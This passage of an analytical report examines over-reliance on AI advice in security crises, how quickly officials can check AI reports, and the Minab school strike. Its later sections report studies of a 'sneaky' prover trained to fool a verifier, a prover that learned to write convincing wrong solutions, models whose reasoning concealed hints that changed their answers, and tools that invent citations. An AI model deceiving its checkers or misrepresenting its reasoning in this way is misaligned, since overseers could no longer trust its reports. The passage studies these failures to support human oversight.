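*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It analyzes 560 assessments, the same number Rosbach and colleagues collected and probably the same data. In 67 assessments, the AI model's advice led an expert to move an estimate across a 25 percent threshold. The expert corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 are about 7 percent of all the assessments. The countdown did not change that rate, but the errors were larger under time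 pressure.

The 7 percent is not directly comparable with the 80 percent in the chatbot experiment. The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI model was right or agreed with the expert, whereas the 80 percent is a share of only the cases in which people asked for an answer and got a wrong one. Pathologists may well resist bad advice better than laypeople do, but these figures don't show by how much.

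### Rejecting advice that is right

In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. They add that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Ignoring a correct warning may therefore feel safer to an official than acting on a false one, whatever the expected losses.

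Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that name. Their participants could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

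Later work found conditions that weaken or reverse the 2015 result. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Most of them had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, which may explain much of the difference from the 2015 result. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

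Shaw and Nave's feedback experiment fits neither pattern neatly. People who learned after every question whether they had been right saw repeatedly that the chatbot had given them wrong answers. They still followed its right answers slightly more often than people without rewards or feedback did, 92 percent of the time compared with 88, and they rejected many more of its wrong ones. They could judge each answer separately, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to choose either the model or the person for a whole series of forecasts. An official is better placed when they can question one claim in an analysis without discarding the rest.

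A deadline can also make people rely too little on advice that arrives late. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. People usually relied on the recommendation less when they had less time to reconsider. A commander who has settled on a plan might well discount even a correct AI assessment if it arrives ten minutes before the aircraft take off.

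### Answering before seeing the advice

If people anchor on an AI system's answer because they see it first, one remedy is to have them give their own answer before they see it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar measures, known as cognitive forcing. One design asked people for their own decision before showing the AI recommendation, one delayed the recommendation, and one showed it only to people who clicked for it. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing people a recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an agency that chooses software by user satisfaction could easily choose a design that reduces it less.

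Swaroop and colleagues found that among people with timers, those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation matched 44 percent of the poor recommendations, compared with 59 percent for those who didn't answer first. They took 55 seconds a puzzle instead of 41. Their average score was almost the same, 0.76 compared with 0.74, perhaps because they also turned down some good recommendations. Without timers, answering first took only three seconds longer, but its effect on over-reliance was too small to distinguish from chance.

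The benefit of answering first seems to go mainly to people who rely heavily on AI. On hard puzzles with timers, answering first raised accuracy from 55 to 70 percent among the more reliant half of participants. The less reliant half was about as accurate either way but took longer when answering first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests asking only people who rely heavily on AI to answer first.

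Swaroop and colleagues found that how much people over-relied on AI advice in the first ten minutes of a session predicted how much they would in the next ten. Personality questionnaires predicted it weakly at best, so they are a poor way to identify people who over-rely. Swaroop's team takes the consistency as evidence of a lasting trait, but a single session cannot show that a person will behave the same way next month.

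Tests in calm conditions might miss over-reliance on AI. In the smaller experiment, people's over-reliance in an opening block with timers predicted their behavior in the rest of the session, while over-reliance in an opening block without timers did not. The comparison without timers included only 41 people, so it may have been too small to detect a link. Still, an agency that wants to know which of its staff will rely too heavily on AI in a crisis should probably test them under time limits.

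Answering first also carries a risk, because people favor advice that agrees with them. When the pathologists' own estimates were wrong, an AI estimate influenced them more if it was close to theirs (a coefficient of 0.60 in the study's statistical model) than if it was far from theirs (0.43). If the expert and the AI model have made the same mistake, their agreement looks like evidence that both are right.

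Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen experts' preference for agreeable advice, but concluded that the countdown had weakened it. They measured how much the gap between an expert's final estimate and the AI model's grew as the original gap widened, and found a slope of 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an expert who gives every AI estimate the same weight, w, ends up a fraction 1 − w of the original gap away from it. A general increase in the weight on AI advice would therefore lower the slope even if the preference for agreeable advice had not changed.

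An official could need much longer than 14 seconds to answer before seeing the AI's analysis. Forming an independent view of what a ship is carrying might take hours and require the same raw intelligence that the AI system used. The official could instead spend a minute or two writing down what they would do now and what finding would change their mind. They would have to do this before reading the analysis or hearing its conclusion from an aide. This suggestion is an extrapolation from the experiments, none of which tested it.

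### Knowing a little about AI

Over-reliance on AI can rise with experience before leveling off. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People with a little more were prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

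They did not test the effect of time pressure, which they considered well established, but their curve is relevant to the pace of adoption. Many users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform must now have only a little experience of AI. If the curve applies to them, giving them access without training could move some from mild distrust to over-reliance.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They reasoned that officers who value speed might defer to a machine, but that learning about military technology and the responsible use of AI might make cadets less likely to do so. The cadets were less prone than the public to both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

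That is encouraging because cadets will soon be officers, but it is weaker evidence that training made the difference, which the researchers say they cannot prove. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and those who did received a small amount of course credit. Horowitz and Kahn had published the public's results by June 2023, so the cadets answered about two years later, when many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Civilian students surveyed in the same month as the cadets would have been a fairer comparison.

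### From puzzles to crises

Most of these participants were laypeople who worked alone for a few minutes on questions with known answers, whereas officials work in teams for hours or days on questions nobody can yet answer. Swaroop and colleagues say they do not know whether experts under time pressure would behave like their participants.

The anchoring effect seems likely to carry over to real crises. In the alien puzzles, all the evidence was on the screen, and people could test the system's reason against the rules in seconds. With timers running, they still matched most of the poor recommendations. If an official reads a mistaken report that a ship is carrying weapons parts, somebody has to find the manifest or telephone a port to discover the error. Accepting the report therefore saves even more effort than accepting a recommendation did in the puzzles.

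The size of the effect in the experiments is much less likely to carry over. Their time limits of 10, 30 or 60 seconds are closer to those of missile warning than to those of a decision about boarding a ship. An official with six hours has time to check the advice but may not do so for reasons the experiments did not examine, such as a full schedule or a belief that somebody else has already checked it.

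Teams could do better or worse than these results suggest. A colleague who has not read the AI analysis can give an independent answer, as a person working alone can by answering before seeing the AI's advice. The experts at the Carnegie workshop also questioned their imaginary assistant at length. But if everyone in the room has read the same AI summary, they share the same anchor. A junior officer may also find it harder to dispute an assessment that a general has already praised.

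The error rates in the experiments were also unusually high. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time by design, and today's leading models would rarely miss such questions unless told to. Better systems make fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose one system is wrong in 20 percent of cases and its users catch half of the errors, while a better one is wrong in 5 percent and its users catch a fifth. Errors then get through in 10 percent of cases with the first system and 4 percent with the second, so the better system is safer overall, although each of its mistakes is more likely to reach the decision-maker.

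All the experiments also gave people an answer to accept or reject. But automation bias includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. An official who assumes there is no problem because an AI system hasn't reported one is making this kind of error, and has no report to prompt a check.

Evidence from real operations could settle some of this, but outsiders can rarely examine it. Hill and Gerras described hurried approvals by operators of Israel's Lavender system, but Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They also think the way Israel used the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the risk of error depended less on operators deferring to the system than on a threshold their superiors had set in advance.

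## Which claims can be checked in minutes, hours or days

Adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, so an official would need about an hour to read a 15,000-word AI-generated report. Checking its sources takes longer. Deep research systems are AI tools that search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted an average of 113 web links per answer from one such system, made by Google. At an illustrative two minutes a link, checking them all would take nearly four hours. An official with half an hour has to choose which claims to check, and some are much quicker to check than others.

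### What each check involves

A single sentence can contain several kinds of claim. Suppose a report reads: "The manifest lists 40 tonnes of aluminum, enough for 2,000 centrifuges, so the shipper is supplying a weapons program that Iran will rush to finish, and the ship must be stopped." The 40 tonnes is a claim about the contents of a source, and the 2,000 centrifuges are the result of a calculation. The claim about the shipper is a causal inference, because it explains why the metal is aboard. The claim that Iran will rush to finish the program is a forecast, and "must be stopped" is a value judgment. The reasoning also depends on an unstated assumption that the manifest is current and genuine.

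The times in the table are rough estimates for one claim.

| Claim | What a check consists of | Who can do it | Time | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a source says | Open the source and compare the passage | Anyone with access to the source | 2 to 10 minutes | A source that is wrong, or contrary sources that the report left out |
| Whether the source is current and genuine | Trace its date and origin, and compare it with newer, independent evidence | The office that collected it, or imagery and document specialists | Minutes for a date, hours or days for a new image or a forgery test | A skilled forgery, or a change since the newest evidence |
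| Calculation | Repeat it from the stated inputs | Anyone competent with a spreadsheet | 5 to 15 minutes | Wrong inputs, or a formula that answers a different question |
| Causal inference | List other explanations and look for evidence that separates them | Subject specialists | Hours to days | An explanation that nobody thought of |
| Forecast of what an opponent will do | Test its premises, and compare it with past behavior and other forecasts | Regional and intelligence specialists | Hours to days, for a partial check | A bluff, or a decision the opponent has not yet made |
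| Value judgment | Find it and ask whether the official shares it | The official who is responsible | Minutes | Whether the official's own priorities are wise |

The time needed to check a claim can depend more on access than on skill. Anyone can compare a quotation with a public web page, but checking a sentence against an intercept requires someone with the right clearance, and finding that person may take hours. How old a source can be and still be useful depends on its subject. A seven-year-old map of a coastline is probably still good, but a photograph of a building from the same year may not be.

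Causal inferences take longer to check because the same fact often fits several explanations. An order for aluminum would look the same on a shipping manifest whether it came from a centrifuge plant or an aircraft factory. In 2002, most U.S. intelligence agencies concluded that the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for uranium centrifuges, but they were for artillery rockets.

Value judgments are easy to overlook when they are written as numbers. The losses in the boarding example were value judgments, so no document could have confirmed them. A checker can only point them out to the official, who may weigh a false boarding against a miss differently.

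### Why a citation is easier to check than an intention

Checking an answer is much faster than producing it when the answer comes with everything needed to test it. An analyst may search thousands of documents for one passage about a cargo, but a checker who has the reference opens only one. Most people need several minutes of trial and error to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 2,021, but only seconds to confirm that 43 times 47 is 2,021. A mathematical proof can take years to find, yet a reader only has to follow the steps that worked, and a computer can check each step if the proof is in a formal language.

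Checking a sum by adding the figures again takes about as long as adding them the first time. The checker saves time by not having to decide which figures to include, which is usually the harder part of the analyst's work. Repeating the sum therefore will not reveal that the analyst chose the wrong figures.

Judgments about an opponent's intentions cannot be checked this quickly. The evidence that would settle them may not exist yet, or may be in private conversations that the opponent has reason to hide, and the opponent's leaders may not have decided what to do. Troop movements, for example, can fit an exercise, a bluff or an attack. The checker therefore has to weigh the same ambiguous evidence as the analyst, which takes about as long as the original work and produces only another opinion.

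Parts of a forecast can still be tested quickly, which may show that the forecast is wrong but can't confirm it. A prediction that missiles will be launched within 96 hours may assume that a certain brigade has left its base, and one recent photograph could show that it hasn't. If the brigade has left, the missiles still might not be launched.

Claims that something doesn't exist are also easier to refute than to confirm. A single document can refute the sentence "No reporting suggests civilian use of the site", but confirming it would mean searching everything anyone has collected about the site. An AI system can produce such a sentence after searching only the databases connected to it.

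### How to spend thirty minutes

An official can rank possible checks by how much expected loss each removes per minute:

score = (chance the claim is wrong × chance the check detects the error × loss if the error stands) / minutes

The table applies this to four claims in an imaginary report. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Claim | Chance wrong | Chance of detection | Loss if the error stands | Minutes | Score |
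|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source claim | 0.10 | 0.95 | 100 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Calculation | 0.05 | 0.99 | 60 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Background fact | 0.15 | 0.95 | 5 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Opponent's intent | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100 | 120 | 0.07 |

With 30 minutes available, the official has just enough time to check the source claim, the calculation and the background fact. This leaves no time to check the judgment about intent, the claim most likely to be wrong. If the losses from errors in the four claims add up, the expected loss before checking is about 54. The three checks remove about 13, and nearly all the remaining 41 comes from the judgment about intent. Calling the report "checked" would therefore mislead the decision-maker about its weakest part. It would be more accurate to say that the other three claims held up and the judgment about intent was not checked.

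Breaking up a large claim can improve the result. Suppose testing one premise of the forecast takes 10 minutes and has a 10 percent chance of exposing a mistake in the forecast. That check scores 0.40 and moves into second place. There is no longer time to check the calculation, but checking the source claim, the premise and the background fact takes 25 minutes and removes slightly more expected loss, about 14.

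The ranking is a rule of thumb and can go wrong when a long check almost fits. With 130 minutes, an official working down the original list would finish the first three checks and have 100 minutes left, too few for the fourth. Checking only the source claim and the opponent's intent would use all 130 minutes and remove 17.5 instead of 13. If the rest of the report depends on one manifest entry, the loss from an error in that entry should include everything that depends on it. Several people can check different claims at once, so a staff of four may have two hours of working time within a half-hour deadline.

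### How often AI research reports cite wrongly

Officials can use published tests to estimate the chance of error in citations. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public AI search tools in August 2025 and found that between 40 and 68 percent of citations from ordinary AI search engines were accurate, and between 31 and 79 percent of those from deep research modes. With a 30 percent chance of error, the source claim in the example would score 2.85 instead of 0.95. The higher score may overstate the danger, because a statement with a bad citation can still be true, but the reader can no longer check it quickly.

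Rao and colleagues tested links from ten AI models and research systems and found that 5 to 18 percent did not load. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it, which gave rates of 3 to 13 percent. They describe these rates as lower bounds, but some of the true rates could be lower, because a real page that the archive never copied would also count as invented.

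The Google system that averaged 113 links per answer also had the highest rate of apparently invented links, 13 percent. OpenAI's deep research system averaged 41 links, with about 3.5 percent apparently invented. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which supplied the questions, had given the Google system its top score for comprehensiveness. Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may do better or worse.

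An official could check a random sample of citations to judge the report as a whole. If one citation in ten is bad, a sample of 15 has about an 80 percent chance of including at least one. Checking 15 citations at two minutes each would take the whole half hour, so sampling makes sense mainly when the report doesn't depend on any single claim. If it does, the official should check the citation for that claim first.

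Statements that combine several sources deserve more suspicion than summaries of one document. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems that divide work among several AI components. They checked sampled sentences from the components against the material each had received. Components that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in about 1 to 15 percent of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarized all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62 percent.

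Nearly 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports began in the component that assembled the reports. About 31 percent of that component's errors were hallucinations, defined as statements that its material did not fully support. The rest were missing or incomplete citations. The tests used only 20 research questions, so the exact rates could change with other topics. The pattern fits the case of the Chinese ship, in which a chatbot reportedly made an error while combining a manifest with other intelligence.

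Readers can't rely on an answer's tone to find its weak points. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 AI responses, including advice on whether to engage or avoid an approaching ship. On a five-point scale, the responses scored well above the midpoint for plausibility but only 2.4 for how openly they showed their sources, assumptions and reasoning. The raters agreed little more than they would have by chance, especially about sources and reasoning. Nias and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity in the responses, but the rating scale could also have been unreliable, which would make the 2.4 less reliable too.

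### What automated checks can take over

Automated fact-checking usually means splitting a text into claims, finding evidence on each one and judging whether the evidence supports it. Software is already good at the simplest check, testing whether a cited page exists. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link-checker and let three AI models use it to correct their own answers. The share of links that did not load fell from between 5 and 16 percent to under 1 percent. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment, but most of the pages the researchers sampled from this group did exist. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links that it had flagged.

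A working link may still lead to a page that contradicts the report. Hirsch and colleagues automated the harder task of comparing a report's sentences with their sources. They had an AI model extract the passages behind each sentence and judge whether they supported it and whether the citations were complete. Its verdict matched the final human label for 76 percent of 50 sentences. At that level of agreement, such a tool is more useful for choosing which sentences a person should read first than for clearing a report for action.

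An earlier system from Google DeepMind, which Jerry Wei and colleagues described in 2024, looked for its own evidence by splitting long answers into individual facts and running a Google search on each. It agreed with human raters on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts, and in a sample of 100 disagreements the researchers judged the system right in 76. It cost less than a twentieth as much as the human raters. But a public search engine cannot confirm a secret intercept, and an agency that used the same method to search its own files could check claims only against what those files contain.

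These tools reduce the checking time in the ranking formula. An agency can also test them on its own reports to estimate how likely they are to detect an error. It should estimate this separately for each kind of claim, because a tool that catches almost every dead link may catch few bad inferences.

### The strike on the school at Minab

A check cannot detect an error in an analysis if both rely on the same outdated record. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media put the total at 182. US officials have told several news organizations that American forces were responsible.

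The school building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the compound by 2016. The school had a website and was active on social media, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). But Just Security reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still labeled it a military target.

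Anyone who checked the target against that label would have wrongly confirmed it as valid. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. Unless they compared old and new satellite images, they would have had little reason to doubt this one. Senator Kaine wrote in a July letter to Hegseth that the school had been on "lists of verified targets" (Senator Kaine's office, 2026). A check against the outdated record has no chance of detecting the error, so it scores zero in the ranking formula however quick it is, even if ten people repeat it.

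Better evidence was available from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes the Los Angeles Times investigation that reported this. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Military doctrine also provides for optional target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

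An internet search might have found the school in minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each search took ten minutes, 1,000 of them would take about 170 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The military could have done much of this work before the war, since it had built up its target lists over decades.

The databases also carried warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of his sources said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were prompts to verify the old intelligence again. If so, the alerts already specified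 the right check, and commanders chose not to make time for it.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists for missing the changes at the site. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault. It said Anthropic's Claude model "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest through the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting platform, which runs on Palantir software. The Decoder, however, wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes that an AI system proposed the school.

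Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relayed a later Bloomberg investigation that gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that faulty intelligence, old images and heavy dependence on AI all contributed. Some US Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

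These accounts are partly compatible. People may have put the error into the database, and others may have failed to look for it because they assumed that Maven would, which would be automation bias by omission. This explanation fits less easily with CNN's report of explicit warnings, unless the staff who trusted Maven and the commanders who bypassed the alerts were different people. The Pentagon's findings could settle this, but The Straits Times reported in October that officials intended to withhold them until after the elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

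Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that mistaken strikes often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing tasks. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. That would bring in evidence from outside the target database, but commanders would also need to allow time to act on the alerts.

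## Reasoning written to be checked

A checker can verify much more in half an hour if the analysis marks which claims matter and where each one came from. Reasoning is legible when a reader can test its steps, sources and assumptions one by one. An agency can require AI systems to write this way, which adds almost no work during a crisis.

### What a legible assessment contains

A legible assessment gives the reader five things:

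- a conclusion with its probability, which the official can compare with the threshold for acting
- the few claims the conclusion depends on, meaning those whose failure would change it
- a source for each claim, precise enough to open at the right line
- the assumptions, including the AI system's own readings of ambiguous evidence
- the evidence that would change the answer, and by how much.

Directive 203 already asks human analysts for most of this, though not for a number saying how far new evidence would move the answer.

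Here is an invented assessment in opaque form:

> Multiple sources indicate that the freighter is very likely carrying centrifuge parts. Its cargo, ownership and recent communications are consistent with known procurement patterns. I recommend intercepting it promptly.

The same assessment in legible form might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | 70 percent chance that the freighter is carrying centrifuge parts |
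| Claim 1 | The cargo includes 300 high-strength steel tubes (manifest of 3 May, line 14) |
| Claim 2 | The buyer supplied a centrifuge plant in 2024 (one informant, unconfirmed; report 212, paragraph 4) |
| Claim 3 | The buyer said the tubes were "for the hall" (intercepted call of 2 May, minute 6) |
| Assumptions | The manifest is the final version. "The hall" means the centrifuge hall, which is the AI system's own reading |
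| What would change the answer | 80 percent if a linguist confirms that reading, 45 percent if "the hall" means something else |

In the earlier ship example, the official should board if the probability is above 62.5 percent. If one word was misread, this assessment would fall from 70 percent to 45, so the official should first call a linguist who can listen to the intercept. The opaque version rests on the same evidence, but its reader would first have to find out what "recent communications" refers to and whether "very likely" follows Directive 203's scale.

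The numbers also allow a check that needs no outside evidence. If r is the chance that the system has read "the hall" correctly, the overall probability has to be the average of the two outcomes:

0.70 = 0.80r + 0.45(1 − r)

This gives an r of about 0.71. If the linguist thinks the reading is no better than a coin toss, the overall probability falls to 62.5 percent, exactly the threshold. If both outcomes had been below 70 percent, the assessment would have been inconsistent.

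Reading such a page takes a minute or two, plus the time to open its sources. As with the format of the Chinese ship report, the layout alone proves nothing, because a chatbot could fill in this table with invented line numbers. The table helps only if somebody checks the cited lines, such as line 14, and even that won't reveal contrary evidence that the AI system left out.

### Whether explanations help readers catch errors

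Most experiments have found that people who see an AI system's reasons do not spot its mistakes more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge beer or book reviews, or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI model was about as accurate as people working alone, so that people and the model could correct each other.

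On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI model 84 percent. People who saw the model's answer and its stated confidence reached 89 percent. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted words that supported the answer, reached 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the logic questions, the researchers had written a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A reader who finds such an argument plausible has learned little about whether the answer is right, because somebody could have written one for any answer.

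The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy on them by about 5 percent when the AI model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to distrust it. They also showed people the argument for the second-best answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

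*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which explanations did help. Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

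The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, but not measurably in small and medium mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues say this is because solving a large maze alone takes much more effort than checking an answer by following a drawn line. When they wrote the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as those who saw no explanation. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

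In one version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version. The larger problem for an official is that the simulated system's explanations always exposed its mistakes. A real AI system that has misread an intercept won't mark the error, and may cite the intercept correctly while getting its meaning wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer, a theory that fits both sets of results. A path through a maze lets the reader verify the solution, and a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia lets them verify Einstein's birthplace. Highlighted words in a film review don't allow this kind of check, because the reader still has to weigh the whole review.

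Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI system alone. In the other 24, people with AI help either didn't outperform both or did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. A fairer test would have people classify the explanations before seeing the results.

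Two of Fok and Weld's maze examples carry over to crisis advice. In the first, a proposed path crosses a wall, but this does not prove that the exit is unreachable, since another path may exist. Similarly, a misquoted manifest discredits a report about a ship but does not clear the ship of suspicion. In the second, the question is which of three exits is closest, so the reader needs the shortest path to each exit, not just a path to the recommended one. An AI system that recommends a blockade as the best option should therefore also set out the strongest version of each alternative. Otherwise, the official can check only that a blockade is possible.

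### Training AI systems to write checkable solutions

Asking an AI system for legible reasoning may not be enough if its training has rewarded something else. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a strong model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), participants made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones.

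Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to train the strong model, the prover, together with a much weaker one, the verifier. They wanted two properties. Completeness means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one that a comparable prover has written to deceive it. The training repeats two steps:

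1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two assigned roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.

The verifier's next round of training includes the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked once tends to stop working. The main experiment used a verifier about a thousand times smaller than the prover, measured by the computing power used in training. A verifier ten times smaller than that made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

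People under the 45-second limit judged the final helpful solutions about as accurately as those the model had written before the training. But the method raised the model's accuracy only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports about 60 percent correct with the method and 80 percent with the reward for correct answers alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. An official may still be better served by an answer that is right 60 percent of the time than by one that is right 80 percent of the time but impossible to check, if a quick check catches most of the errors and there is somebody else to ask.

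The loss of accuracy that comes with making solutions checkable may also be avoidable. Kim and Lee let one model solve problems without having to make its solutions checkable, and trained a second to rewrite those solutions in checkable form. The original solutions were right on 57.0 percent of test problems and the rewritten ones on 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for their version of the original method. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

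There are two good reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to strategy. The training needs thousands of problems with known answers, but a government learns only the outcome of the strategy it chose, perhaps years later, and never what the alternatives would have done. School mathematics problems also contain everything the verifier needs, whereas a strategic assessment can be internally consistent and still rest on an outdated record, as the targeting of the school at Minab did.

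An agency without known answers might reward an AI system whenever analysts find its reports convincing. Kirchner and colleagues tested a similar approach, rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier. In the early rounds, the prover learned to write convincing solutions that were mostly wrong. More rounds generally made the verifier harder to exploit, but again relied on known answers. The researchers found no evidence that this version of the training made solutions easier for people to judge.

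### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Kim and Lee's second model explains an answer produced by another model, the solver. Its explanation may be correct and easy to follow without describing how the solver reached the answer. A single AI system can also explain its own answer without describing how it reached it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the system's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer.

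In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning disclosed what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader couldn't take length as a sign that nothing had been left out.

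Tests without planted hints gave much lower rates of unfaithfulness. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. This kind of rationalization appeared in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had already changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions across ordinary questions.

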